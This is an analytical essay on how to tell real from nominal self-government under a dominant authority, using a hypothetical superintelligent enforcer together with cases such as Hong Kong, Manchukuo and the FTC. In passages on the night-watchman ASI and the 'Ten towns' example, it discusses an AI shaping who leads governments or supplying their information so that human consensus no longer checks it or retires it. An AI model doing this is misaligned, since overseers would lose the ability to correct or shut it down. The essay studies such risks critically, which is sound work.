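# How to tell real autonomy from nominal autonomy under a dominant authority

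## Self-government under an authority that can always step in

Political autonomy is the capacity of a person, community or institution to govern itself. Very few bodies have it without someone above them. Provinces govern themselves inside federations, regulatory agencies work under legislatures that can rewrite their powers, and small states often depend on a stronger patron for survival. The weaker party may run its own affairs for years without interference, but an outsider will still have trouble telling whether it really governs itself or has learned what the stronger party will tolerate and stays within those limits.

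The same difficulty arises, in a harder form, in some proposals for the age of advanced AI. In these proposals, a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than any human or institution) would have enough power to stop any war or engineered plague, and would leave everything else to the people and states below it. Such a machine would be an enforcer, meaning an actor that can override everyone below it and that none of them can defeat. A local actor is the person, town, province, agency or state whose autonomy is in question.

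### An enforcer with a narrow mandate

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general concept in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a friendly superintelligent machine would all qualify.

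The definition of a singleton therefore leaves open how much the agency at the top decides. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain many independent agents with disparate goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might even make itself "virtually undetectable in the day-to-day dealings of its inhabitants" and act only as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" such as security. He also cautions that while some singletons would micromanage and expand their own powers, as large human bureaucracies tend to, others might not. An enforcer that nobody notices may leave people alone, or it may influence them in ways they cannot see.

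The essay *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a more concrete design for an artificial superintelligence (ASI). The name alludes to the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a minimal government protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on force. The essay applies this idea to world politics. The ASI would stop countries from invading one another, stop large-scale bioterrorism, and stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence that could take away its ability to keep the peace. States would still handle ordinary crime, including single murders. The ASI would also warn before it acted. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead anyway, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people.

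Even this mandate is wider than it looks. The night-watchman essay also has the machine block premature claims to outer space, prevent AI-enforced authoritarianism from becoming permanent, and forbid underhanded tactics such as extortion when states negotiate. To police extortion, it would have to judge how governments bargain with one another, which covers a good part of diplomacy. An enforcer can also change the outcome of disputes in which it does not intervene. A reader who replied to the essay pointed out that the possibility of war shapes geopolitics today, so once the machine rules war out, much depends on what replaces it as the last resort.

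Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, lists the conditions for a similar arrangement. A constitution confines the superintelligence to a specified domain, and lower-tier institutions keep full authority over everything they have not delegated upward. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve the machine's role and must periodically reauthorise it. Rost doubts that these bounds would hold, and argues that formal democratic authorisation becomes nominal once the governed can no longer meaningfully contest what the governor does.

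### The shadow of hierarchy

Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the influence an authority has because it could intervene, even when it does not. In *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance*, Héritier and Lehmkuhl describe how this works on industries in the European Union. Legislators threaten adverse legislation or offer inducements, and firms change their behaviour to accommodate them. How firms respond to a threat depends on how likely they think legislators are to carry it out, and in what form. In the simplest version, a firm that expects a law with probability *p*, and would lose *L* under it, has reason to regulate itself if doing so would avert the law and cost less than *p* × *L*.

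According to Héritier and Lehmkuhl, the European plastics industry began to regulate itself because the European Commission might otherwise legislate, and the paper industry did so because the Commission might tighten existing legislation. But the threat was less credible because the Commission's environment department wanted legislation while its enterprise department preferred self-regulation. The Commission also did not closely monitor what the industries then did. As a result, the plastics scheme achieved little. The paper scheme did better because market incentives pushed firms in the same direction.

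Börzel (2007) states in *European Governance* that where one set of rules dominates another, those who act under the dominant set can change the terms for everyone below and step in to correct or replace results, and the actors below adjust their behaviour accordingly. This depends on people believing the authority's threats. Börzel (2010) argues in *Governance with/out Government* that where governments are too weak to threaten intervention, businesses and civil society have few incentives to cooperate in providing common goods.

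A superintelligent enforcer would be at the opposite end of the scale from those weak governments. Local actors would have almost no reason to doubt that it would act within its mandate, so *p* would be close to 1 there. They would be uncertain about where the mandate ends. A cautious actor that cannot locate the boundary will stay well back from it, so the shadow can extend beyond the mandate. When an actor changes its behaviour in advance because it expects the authority to object, political scientists call this an anticipated reaction.

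Self-government in the shadow of a higher authority can be real. Börzel treats the shadow as an incentive that helps voluntary coordination emerge and work, and an industry that writes its own recycling rules under threat of legislation is still writing them itself. Knowing that a shadow exists is not enough to determine how much of local actors' behavior it explains.

### Nominal autonomy, substantive autonomy and discretion

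A local actor has substantive autonomy when it forms its own aims and those aims explain what it does. Its autonomy is nominal when self-government exists in law or in name but does not explain what the actor does. A town council that holds every vote its charter provides for has only nominal autonomy if it settles each one by guessing what the enforcer wants. Autonomy has to be judged separately for each area of decision, because a town that is forbidden to create a plague can still have full substantive autonomy over its schools.

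Discretion is narrower than autonomy. It is the leeway an authority grants a local actor over a given set of decisions. Much of the research on government agencies treats the two as the same thing. Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon aim to separate them in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*. In their account, an autonomous agency must form its goals independently and have policy capacity.

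Independent goal formation means that an agency's goals do not simply derive from outsiders' demands. Its first part, differentiation, requires that the process that produced the goals could have produced ones outsiders did not want. Its second part, coherence, requires that the agency's members recognise and endorse a common set of goals. Caughey and colleagues add that an organisation cannot have autonomous preferences if it depends totally on outsiders for its information about the world. They had ordinary agencies in mind, but any government that came to rely on a superintelligence for its picture of events would struggle to meet this condition.

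Policy capacity is the ability to turn goals into results. It requires enough resources, such as money, staff and a legal mandate, and it requires that outsiders do not block the agency's actions, reverse them or punish the agency for them. Autonomy requires both goal formation and policy capacity, and an agency can have more or less of each. Caughey and colleagues also treat autonomy as a property of the agency itself, not of its relation to any one superior, so an agency that escapes the legislature's control only to fall under an interest group's is not highly autonomous.

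Their account builds on the historical work of the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he holds that bureaucratic autonomy occurs when officials act on their own wishes and politicians and organised interests defer to them, even though they would prefer some other action or none. His opening example is Gifford Pinchot, chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture, who won control of the national forest reserves in 1905 against the opposition of the Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon. Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the 1905 act had not provided for, and Congress did not stop him. The Interior Department, which lost the forests to him, had enormous formal authority, including the power to distribute billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans. Yet it ran the pensions as congressional Republicans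 and the veterans' organisation, the Grand Army of the Republic, wanted. Carpenter elsewhere calls discretion "only a bare tendril of autonomy", because discretion is part of a bargain that politicians strike with an agency, whereas an autonomous agency can change what the politicians want.

Carpenter's fuller definition counts an agency as autonomous when it is politically distinct from other actors and follows its own wishes in sustained patterns of action that elected authorities, organised interests and courts will not check or reverse. The definition requires the agency's preferences to differ from everyone else's. Caughey and colleagues object that an agency which reached the legislature's view independently would then not count as autonomous, and that one which won the legislature over would lose its autonomy by succeeding. They require only that the preferences could have diverged.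 Their version suits the case of an enforcer better, since a population that sincerely wants no plagues is no less self-governing for agreeing with the enforcer. However, they acknowledge that observers may be able to detect autonomy only when preferences do conflict. Under Carpenter's version, an investigator at least knows to look for a clash and see who won.

This work is also hard to carry over because the agencies Carpenter studied gained autonomy through leverage: he finds that they built reputations and coalitions that made it politically damaging for politicians to overrule them. Local actors have no comparable leverage over an enforcer that faces no election and fears no defeat, unless its builders design some in. Without it, everything the local actors keep might be discretion that the enforcer could withdraw. Their aims could still be their own and explain what they do, but whether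 that is enough for autonomy is disputed, especially by those who understand freedom as non-domination, the absence of anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere.

### What depends on the answer

Someone deciding whether to accept an enforcer has to weigh the problems it could solve against the risk that it goes bad. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve problems that a world of many independent powers may be unable to, such as arms races in weapons that could cause extinction and a race to colonise space that would burn up its resources. But when a single state goes bad today, rivals overtake it, some of its people emigrate, and more flourishing societies serve as a model for reform. He warns that none of these correctives would operate in a bad singleton, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make it permanently stable.

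In exchange for protection, local actors with substantive autonomy give up little more than the freedom to cause or threaten catastrophes. If their autonomy is only nominal, they give up control of all their politics for the same protection and may never regain that control. But a state that mistakes real autonomy for a sham, simply because an enforcer stands over it, may turn down protection it needs.

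The answer also affects how well the safeguards would work. The night-watchman essay proposes that the major powers agree on the machine's duties and verify, as far as they can, that its makers trained it to follow them. That verification covers the machine's instructions but not how governments will behave once they know the machine is there. The essay also suggests letting a consensus of the major powers amend the machine's duties or retire it, in the hope that humanity will be wiser by then. This safeguard depends on substantive autonomy. If the machine has shaped who leads those powers, or supplies most of what they know about its performance, their consensus may reproduce its aims, in which case they will not use their ability to retire it.

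### Ten towns

In an invented example, ten towns live under an enforcer, and each chooses a level from 1 to 10 for some policy, such as how powerful a technology it permits. The first town prefers level 1, the second prefers level 2, and so on up to the tenth. Without the enforcer, each town would choose the level it prefers.

In Case A the enforcer resets anything above 8 to 8, and the towns know it. The two towns that prefer 9 and 10 end up at 8, and the other eight towns get what they want.

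In Case B the true limit is still 8, but the towns believe it is 4 and stay at or below 4. The towns that prefer 5, 6, 7 and 8 give up levels the enforcer would have allowed. A vaguely worded mandate could produce this belief without anyone deceiving the towns.

In Case C the limit is again 8, but the enforcer has influenced who leads the towns. Six of the ten towns have changed their preferences as a result, and all ten now choose exactly what they prefer.

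In Case D the enforcer assigns each town a different level by lot, and what the towns prefer plays no part.

| Case | Levels the towns prefer | Levels that result |
|---|---|---|
| A: known limit of 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8, 8 |
| B: limit of 8, believed to be 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
| C: limit of 8, influenced leadership | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
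| D: assignment by lot | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 to 10, each once, in random order |

In the terms of Caughey and colleagues, two towns in Case A have restricted capacity, but no town's goals are affected. Goals are also unaffected in Case B, but a false belief restricts capacity much more than the enforcer does. In Case C, the towns have all the capacity they could use, but six of them don't form their goals independently. In Case D, the towns have no capacity, since a town gets its preferred level only by luck. Cases B and C produce the same levels even though the situations differ, which social scientists call observational equivalence.

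An observer who cannot know what the towns or the enforcer are thinking has to rely on outward signs. The powers the towns hold on paper are the easiest to check. The observer could also examine which options the towns can carry through and do pursue, estimate how they would behave without the enforcer, or measure how diverse their outcomes are. Another possible sign is that a town has refused something the enforcer wanted and did not suffer for it. The last sign is whether anything limits the enforcer's power to intervene, and who could hold it to those limits.

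## Powers on paper and the legal tests of real independence

Anyone with access to a country's laws can check a province's legal powers, so political scientists have measured this sign of autonomy more thoroughly than any other. Their most developed measure is the Regional Authority Index (RAI), which Hooghe, Marks, Schakel and colleagues (2016) explain in *Transparency in Measurement*. It gives a yearly score to each government between the national and local levels, such as a province. The current dataset, described on the project's page *Regional Authority*, covers 96 countries from 1950 to 2018.

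### Ten dimensions of regional authority

The index measures self-rule, the authority a regional government exercises over the people in its own territory, and shared rule, its say in how the whole country is run. Each has five dimensions, and each dimension is a scale of legal arrangements. Coders score a region by matching its laws to a point on each scale, not by judging how independent it seems. The maximum score is 30, with 18 points for self-rule and 12 for shared rule.

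The table shortens the ladders slightly. The last column gives the scores for Hong Kong, which Britain returned to China in 1997. The scores come from *China* (Shair-Rosenfield, Ai and colleagues, 2020).

| Dimension | Scale | Hong Kong, 1997–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rule** | | |
| Institutional depth | 0: no general administration. 1: an outpost of the centre. 2: own decisions, subject to a central veto. 3: own decisions, no veto | 3, then 2 from 2014 |
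| Policy scope | 1: authority in one of four fields (economy; culture and education; welfare; a last group made up of police, local government, own institutions and residual powers). 2: in two fields. 3: in the last group and two others. 4: also over immigration or citizenship | 4 |
| Fiscal autonomy | 0: centre sets all regional taxes. 1: region sets the rate of minor taxes. 2: also their base. 3: the rate of a major tax. 4: also its base | 4 |
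| Borrowing autonomy | 0: no borrowing. 1: with prior permission and central limits. 2: without permission but within limits. 3: no central limits | 3 |
| Representation | Assembly: 0 if none, 1 if indirectly elected, 2 if directly elected. Executive: 0 if the centre appoints it, 1 if centre and region do so jointly, 2 if the region chooses it | 1, then 2 from 2007 |
| **Shared rule** | | |
| Law making | Half a point each if regions are the unit of representation in a national chamber, if regional governments choose members, if regions hold a majority there, and if that chamber has extensive powers | 0.5 |
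| Executive control | 0: no routine meetings with the centre. 1: routine meetings. 2: routine meetings with binding results | 0 |
| Fiscal control | Over the sharing of national taxes, 0: no say. 1: negotiation. 2: a veto | 0 |
| Borrowing control | Over the rules on public borrowing, 0: no say. 1: negotiation. 2: a veto | 0 |
| Constitutional reform | 0: centre or national electorate decides alone. 1: a chamber of the regions can delay change or raise the hurdle. 2: regional governments can do so. 3: a chamber of the regions has a veto. 4: regional governments have a veto | 2 |

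Most of Hong Kong's points come directly from its constitution, the Basic Law. The city runs its own tax system, keeps the revenue, borrows freely and controls its own immigration, which gives it full marks on policy scope, fiscal autonomy and borrowing autonomy.

On representation, the city got nothing for its chief executive, because Beijing controls the list of candidates and appoints the winner. The assembly scored 1 at first. It moved up to 2 once voters directly elected half its members and the committee that had picked some of the others lost its seats. (The text of the profile dates this to 2008 and its table to 2007.)

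Scoring institutional depth took more judgement. The Standing Committee of China's national legislature may send back any Hong Kong law that it thinks breaches the Basic Law, which looks like a veto. Shair-Rosenfield and colleagues still gave the city a 3 until 2013, because no other law or policy had put that control into effect. In a 2014 white paper, the Chinese government claimed "overall jurisdiction" over Hong Kong and a power to oversee its autonomy. The score dropped to 2, although the white paper amended no statute. So even a measure of written powers depends on how coders interpret the central government's intentions and how they treat unused vetoes, such as the Canadian federal government's veto over provincial laws.

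Hong Kong has almost no shared rule. It gets half a point for sending deputies to the national legislature and 2 points on constitutional reform, because a committee must consider any amendment to the Basic Law before the national legislature votes on it. Half the committee's members come from Hong Kong, and its review can delay the change. Hong Kong's total score was 17.5 in 1997, 18.5 in 2013 and 17.5 in 2018, when an ordinary Chinese province scored 7.5.

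### Why the index codes rules and not behaviour

Hooghe and colleagues measure only formal power in legal rules. They leave out informal arrangements, political parties, the quality of leaders and corruption, as well as all local government with an average population below about 150,000. They give two main reasons for measuring only formal power. Laws and decrees are public, so other researchers can check a score and dispute it. Researchers also can't test whether party discipline, for example, weakens regional governments if their measure of regional government already includes it.

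The coders give the example of Malaysia, where the states of Sabah and Sarawak may levy an extra sales tax without asking the central government. The states did not use this power until 2008, after opponents of the ruling coalition won regional elections, but the coders count it in the earlier years too.

The scores do make some allowance for practice. Peru's 1979 constitution gave its departments wide powers to tax, but no government passed the laws to apply them, so the departments get no points for taxation. Argentina's constitution allows the federal government to take over a province only in an emergency, but takeovers became routine, so they count against the provinces (Niedzwiecki, Chapman Osterkatz and colleagues, 2018, *The RAI travels to Latin America*). In Hong Kong, however, informal pressure did not lower the score for policy scope, which stays at 4. The Hong Kong profile records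 that China's education minister pressed the city to teach national education and that Hong Kong officials tried to remove protests and riots from the history curriculum, and it calls this a deterioration of autonomy.

These choices are sensible for comparing federations, but they leave out most of what separates substantive from nominal autonomy. A province that does only what it guesses the capital wants could score all 30 points. Among the ten towns, the index could distinguish Case D, the assignment by lot, but it would score Cases A, B and C alike. The legal limit is the same in all three, and neither the false belief in B nor the influenced leadership in C appears in any law.

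### Spending and the freedom to decide

Economists often use a simpler measure, the share of public money that passes through regional or local governments. This can mislead, because a central government can give a region a large budget along with instructions for spending it. Niedzwiecki and colleagues illustrate the problem with Uruguay and Bolivia. Departments account for 15.4% of all government spending in Uruguay and 7.2% in Bolivia, yet the Uruguayan departments have less authority over taxes.

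Hooghe and colleagues find the same problem in the Nordic countries. By the International Monetary Fund's figures, Sweden, Norway, Finland and Denmark are on average as decentralised as the United States or Germany, and more than twice as decentralised as Spain, Italy or France. But Nordic local governments tax and spend according to national laws. The same statistics also count Belgium's communities, which are among the strongest regional governments anywhere, as part of central government, so Belgium comes out as the most centralised country in the OECD.

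In *Spending Autonomy of Sub-central Governments*, Kantorowicz and van Grieken (2019) tried to measure how much freedom sub-central governments have over their spending. In early 2018 they sent countries a questionnaire about education, care for the elderly, transport, housing and health care, and 21 countries answered in full. It distinguished several kinds of autonomy. Managerial autonomy is freedom to choose inputs, such as staff. Policy autonomy is freedom to decide what a service is for, whom it serves and how much of it to provide. The others concern how far the centre constrains budgets and outputs.

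On average, regional and local governments had much more managerial autonomy than policy autonomy. A town might choose its teachers but have little say in what they are supposed to achieve. This matters when judging self-government under an enforcer, because a local government can make many decisions while carrying out somebody else's aims.

Canada, Switzerland, Belgium and Finland had the highest overall scores, and Luxembourg, Ireland and Israel were among the lowest. The scores correlate strongly with the RAI, which Kantorowicz and van Grieken take as support for their measure. But Finland's high score is awkward because Hooghe and colleagues use Finland as an example of a country whose budget figures exaggerate its decentralisation. The discrepancy may arise partly because the RAI leaves out local government, which does most of the spending in Finland. Both measures record who is entitled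 to decide, so their agreement cannot show that those people decide freely.

### Hong Kong after 2020

Hong Kong is a harder case than most places for judging autonomy by written powers, because its powers are broad and most are still in force. Article 2 of the Basic Law grants the city a high degree of autonomy, including its own executive, its own legislature, and courts that have the final say in cases. Article 22 forbids central government departments to interfere in affairs Hong Kong administers on its own. Articles 45 and 68 set universal suffrage as the ultimate aim for choosing the chief executive and the whole legislature. But Article 158 gives the power to interpret the Basic Law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress in Beijing.

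In June 2020 the Standing Committee passed a National Security Law for Hong Kong and brought it into force without a vote in the city's legislature. The law criminalised secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, and set up a mainland security office in the city that can take over certain serious cases. By the end of 2025 the authorities had arrested 385 people for national security offences and courts had convicted at least 174, according to Hong Kong government figures in Hivos' *Enabling Environment Snapshot Hong Kong* (2026).

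In March 2021 Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. The legislature grew from 70 seats to 90, while the number of directly elected members fell from 35 to 20. A largely pro-Beijing Election Committee fills 40 seats, and a new committee vets every candidate. Almost no opposition members remained in the legislature after the changes.

The RAI has no scores for Hong Kong after 2018. Researchers at the University of Bergen are extending the index to 2025, but only for 45 European and OECD countries. Applying the old rules to the new system gives a rough estimate. The assembly's score would probably drop from 2 to 1, since the change reverses the reform that had earned the extra point. A strict coder might also remove the 2 points for constitutional reform, because Beijing changed the election rules without the consent of Hong Kong's legislature. The total would then be between 14.5 and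 16.5, down from 17.5. Taxes, borrowing and immigration would still earn full marks, and the city would still score about twice as high as a province.

Governments have made much firmer judgments about the same events. Under the US Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the US Secretary of State must certify at least once a year whether Hong Kong still warrants the separate treatment it had under American law before 1997. In its report covering June 2020 to February 2021, the US State Department found that Beijing's actions were inconsistent with the Basic Law and with the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, the treaty that promised the city a high degree of autonomy. The Secretary certified that separate treatment was no longer warranted. According to the campaign group Hong Kong Watch's *Briefing on Human Rights Developments* (2026), the report submitted in April 2026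 reached the same conclusion, citing the systematic undermining of political autonomy and the rule of law.

Hong Kong's government rejected the report the next day (HKSAR Government, 2026). It maintained that the city enjoys a high degree of autonomy directly under the central government, and that national security is in any case a matter for the central authorities. It cited the articles of the Basic Law on the independence of the courts. It also praised the new legislature, which it said had broken free of "confrontation, polarisation" and now worked efficiently. When a US congressional commission published its own criticism in November 2026, Hong Kong's Information Services Department gave much the same answer in *強烈譴責美方詆毀香港* (2026), again citing the Constitution and the Basic Law as the basis for the city's autonomy.

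The two governments mostly agree on which laws Beijing passed and how the seats are now filled, but they disagree about what the written promise covered. The 2020 law took nothing away from Hong Kong if security was always Beijing's business, but it took away a great deal if autonomy included the right to organise an opposition and win elections with it. The text cannot settle this because Beijing has the final word on what it means. Beijing used a similar power over the security law in December 2022, after Hong Kong's highest court had allowed the publisher Jimmy Lai to hire a British barrister. The Standing Committee issued an interpretation that required the chief executive's approval for such lawyers. The Hong Kong government points out that the interpretation did not deal directly with Lai's case, which is true of its wording.

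The quiet legislature is a good example of observational equivalence, because it would look the same whether the new members sincerely agreed with Beijing or the vetting had kept out everyone who did not. The Hong Kong government considers the lack of conflict an achievement, while its critics see a sign that something is wrong. In the terms Caughey and colleagues use, vetting damages the differentiation of the city's goals, because the political process can no longer easily produce goals that Beijing does not want. The city still has most of its capacity to act on the goals it has.

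The British assessment of Hong Kong's autonomy is more informative than the American one because it treats each area of decision separately, while American law requires a single verdict. The UK Foreign Office's *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), published in March, describes developments that undermine political autonomy. It also concludes that Hong Kong keeps a high degree of autonomy in economic, monetary and financial affairs, a finding that Hong Kong Watch objects to in *UK Foreign Office publishes latest six-monthly report on Hong Kong*. None of these governments is neutral, however. The American verdict determines how the United States treats Hong Kong's trade, and Hong Kong's own government could hardly report losing its autonomy even if it had.

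### Formal and actual independence

International lawyers have dealt with sham self-government for longer than political scientists have, because occupying powers usually give their puppet states a complete set of institutions. *The Creation of States in International Law*, by the Australian jurist James Crawford, first published in 1979, is the standard modern treatment and distinguishes formal from actual independence. A state is formally independent when the powers to govern its territory belong to its own authorities and no other state has a legal claim to exercise them. It is actually independent when those authorities have at least a minimum of real power to govern.

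A state can sign burdensome treaties, host foreign bases, follow an ally's lead, or be tiny and poor, and still be both formally and actually independent. It lacks formal independence if another state has a discretionary legal right to intervene in its internal affairs. It lacks actual independence if a foreign power systematically and permanently overrides its decisions on a wide range of important matters.

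Crawford identifies a puppet state by four signs: outside force created it illegally, most of its people do not support it, foreigners direct it on important matters, and foreign nationals fill its senior posts. A state that received its independence lawfully from its former ruler is presumed independent, while the independence of one that appeared under foreign occupation must be shown.

On these criteria, a state's formal independence would depend heavily on the enforcer's mandate. If the enforcer could step in whenever it saw fit, every state beneath it would lose formal independence. A treaty that confined it to listed catastrophes might leave formal independence in place, as other treaties do. Whether those states were actually independent would remain an open question, and the courts and commissions that have tried to answer it have looked at quite different evidence.

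In 1931 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's World Court, had to decide whether Austria could form a customs union with Germany. The 1919 peace treaty barred Austria from giving up its independence without the League of Nations' consent, and in 1922 Austria had also promised, in return for a loan, not to compromise its economic independence. The Court took independence to mean that Austria kept the sole right to decide economic, political, financial and all other matters. It advised, by eight votes to seven, that the union would break the 1922 promise.

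The judges had only a plan to assess, so they relied on its text and probable effects. The seven dissenters pointed out that the obligations were mutual and that nothing in the plan placed Austria under German authority. The Italian judge Dionisio Anzilotti voted with the majority but defined independence more narrowly. He considered a state independent, however heavy its obligations, as long as they did not put it under another state's legal authority. He objected to the customs union because the treaties also protected Austria against future danger, and because Germany's economy was so much larger and the movement to unite the two countries so strong.

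Anzilotti's definition is clear and easy to apply, but it misses a patron that rules by threats, since such a patron never needs legal authority. The majority's approach can catch that patron, but it requires judges to predict politics. Both could miss what happened outside the courtroom, where France was deciding for Austria while Austria's sole right of decision remained intact on paper. Austria and Germany had dropped the plan two days before the opinion came out, largely because France had used Austria's banking crisis to put pressure on Vienna.

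### Manchukuo

Japanese troops seized Manchuria, in north-eastern China, after September 1931, and a state called Manchukuo was proclaimed there in March 1932. It had a head of state (Puyi, the last emperor of China), a cabinet and its own laws. The League of Nations sent a commission under the British peer Lord Lytton, which spent about six weeks in Manchuria and reported that autumn.

The commission examined how the state had begun, who ran it and what its inhabitants thought. It concluded that the state could not have been formed without Japanese troops and the activities of Japanese officials, and so did not result from a genuine and spontaneous independence movement. The prime minister and his ministers were all Chinese, but Japanese officials headed the departments' boards of general affairs, which held the most actual power. Nearly 200 Japanese held posts in the central government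 alone.

Public opinion was harder to establish. Most of the delegations that met the commission came through the Japanese or Manchukuo authorities, and some of their members later confided that Japanese officials had written or revised their statements. The commission also received 1,550 letters, all but two of them bitterly hostile to the new government. It concluded that the local Chinese regarded that government as a tool of the Japanese. The League's Assembly endorsed the findings in February 1933, and Japan announced its withdrawal from the League the following month.

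This was much better evidence than a constitution, and it came from looking past official titles to see who held power. The inquiry worked because Japan's control was crude. Japan needed soldiers on the streets and its own people in government offices, and it could not stop the letters. The same inquiry would have trouble detecting control by a patron that chose sympathetic locals and left them in charge, and more trouble if the patron could influence what the letters said.

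### Northern Cyprus and Transnistria

Turkish troops have been in northern Cyprus since 1974, and in 1983 the Turkish Cypriot authorities declared a republic that only Turkey recognises. Transnistria broke away from Moldova in the early 1990s with Russian help, and no member of the United Nations recognises it. Both have had their own presidents, parliaments and courts. When people harmed by these authorities sued Turkey and Russia, the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether each state was responsible for the local authorities' actions.

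In *Loizidou v Turkey* (1996), a case about a Greek Cypriot's access to her property, the Court held that Turkey had effective overall control of northern Cyprus because it had more than 30,000 troops there. The Court did not need to decide whether Turkey also controlled the local authorities' policies in detail. In *Cyprus v Turkey* (2001), it added that Turkey was responsible for the local administration's acts because the administration survived through Turkish military and other support.

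Russia had far fewer soldiers in Transnistria, so the Court gave more weight to other kinds of help. In *Ilaşcu and Others v Moldova and Russia* (2004), it found that the regime was under Russia's effective authority, or at the very least its decisive influence, and survived through Russian military, economic, financial and political support. The evidence included Russian arms and troops, help in setting up the regime, and gas supplied on favourable terms.

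This reasoning suits a human rights court, which wants to prevent a state from avoiding its duties by acting through a client. It is much less suited to measuring autonomy, as *Catan and Others v Moldova and Russia* (2012) shows. Transnistrian authorities had tried to close schools that taught Moldovan, in effect Romanian, in the Latin alphabet. The Court found no evidence that Russia had taken part in or approved of this policy, and noted that Russian mediators had helped get the schools reopened. It still held Russia responsible because the regime depended so heavily on Russian support.

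On those facts, the Transnistrian authorities seem to have had their own aim and acted on it, which is a sign of substantive autonomy in that one area, however badly they used it. The Court could ignore this because dependence was enough for its purpose, but political scientists who build indices of patron influence have to separate autonomy from dependence. If an enforcer kept the peace everywhere, many small states would owe their survival to its protection, and a test based on survival would not distinguish those that governed themselves from those that did not.

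## Why a lack of intervention proves little

Coders for the Regional Authority Index have to decide how to treat a veto that a central government holds but does not use. An enforcer's whole record would raise the same problem, because an enforcer has nothing to overrule if no town does anything it would object to. If a superintelligence had not overruled any town in twenty years, that would not prove that the towns governed themselves, though its supporters could offer it as proof.

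The argument against trusting such a record has four steps:

1. Local actors can foresee how the enforcer would respond to what they might do.
2. They prefer to avoid an intervention.
3. They therefore choose only among things the enforcer will accept.
4. The enforcer has no reason to step in, so the record shows no interventions.

An enforcer has no reason to intervene against a local actor that obeys it in everything. It also has no reason to intervene against one that never thinks about the enforcer but whose own wishes all happen to fall within its limits. A lack of intervention is therefore equally consistent with complete control and complete independence.

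### The zone of acceptance

In political science, an authority's "zone of acceptance" is the set of policies it will not or cannot overturn. According to Caughey and colleagues, formal models of bureaucracy usually measure an agency's autonomy by the size of this zone.

In a simple version, an authority most prefers level *e* on some scale and considers intervening as bad as tolerating a policy *k* levels away from *e*. It leaves a policy *x* alone as long as |*x* − *e*| ≤ *k*. If *e* is 3 and *k* is 5, the tolerated zone runs up to level 8, which is the true limit in the ten towns. A town that knows this chooses the level it prefers if that level is inside the zone, and chooses 8 if it prefers something higher. In both cases, the authority has no reason to intervene.

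An authority may be unable to overturn a policy it dislikes. McCubbins explains in *Abdication or Delegation?* that reversing an American agency by legislation normally requires the House, the Senate and the president to agree, so an agency can protect a policy by pleasing one of them. The more these overseers disagree, the wider the agency's zone. An enforcer with one set of aims and no rivals would have no such disagreements for an agency to use. Intervening might also be very easy for it, which would make *k* small. It would then leave a wide zone only if its mandate obliged it to tolerate things it did not prefer.

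A long record without interventions is good evidence against regular defiance. Suppose an actor wants something outside the zone one time in ten and always goes ahead, and the enforcer never misses a violation. The actor would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of getting through fifty decisions without an intervention (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). But the record doesn't show whether the actor had no wish to leave the zone or suppressed such wishes.

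### Anticipated reactions

The political scientist Carl Friedrich formulated the "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s. In one of his examples, someone privately asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, how much public opinion influenced foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which the public had forced the office to change course. Friedrich replied that Crowe had forgotten how his colleagues considered, almost every day, the way Parliament and the public would take a proposed move. They rarely had to reverse a policy because they avoided the ones that would cause an outcry.

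Friedrich's rule is that a person or group that has forced even one or two reversals probably influences many other decisions too. Crowe took the Venezuelan dispute as a sign that the public mattered little, but Friedrich's rule suggests that the public mattered a great deal. The rule gives an investigator grounds to suspect hidden influence, but no way to measure it.

### The Federal Trade Commission

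Two economists tried to measure this at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law. In the 1970s the commission sued the largest oil companies and cereal makers, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising aimed at children. By 1979 it had a reputation for being out of control. The Senate held hearings that September, and over the next two years Congress halted the rule on children's advertising, stopped the most controversial investigations and placed new limits on the commission's powers.

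*The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (Weingast and Moran, 1982) argues that Congress can control agencies effectively with little visible oversight, because hearings take time and money, and a committee whose threats work seldom needs to hold one. Scholars who thought that agencies largely ran themselves had pointed out that Congress held few oversight hearings, gave appointments and budgets only perfunctory attention, and often knew little about what agencies did. Since effective control could produce the same pattern, Weingast and Moran looked instead at whether the Federal Trade Commission's choices followed the wishes of the senators who oversaw it.

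Weingast and Moran estimated those wishes from the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal lobbying group, gives to members of Congress. The ratings alone predicted 82% of individual senators' votes on FTC matters. They then compared the ratings of the Senate's Subcommittee on Consumer Affairs with the mix of cases the commission brought from 1964 to 1976. When the subcommittee was more liberal, a larger share of cases came under the Truth-in-Lending Act, a consumer law, and a smaller share under older statutes such as the Robinson-Patman Act, which protects small businesses.

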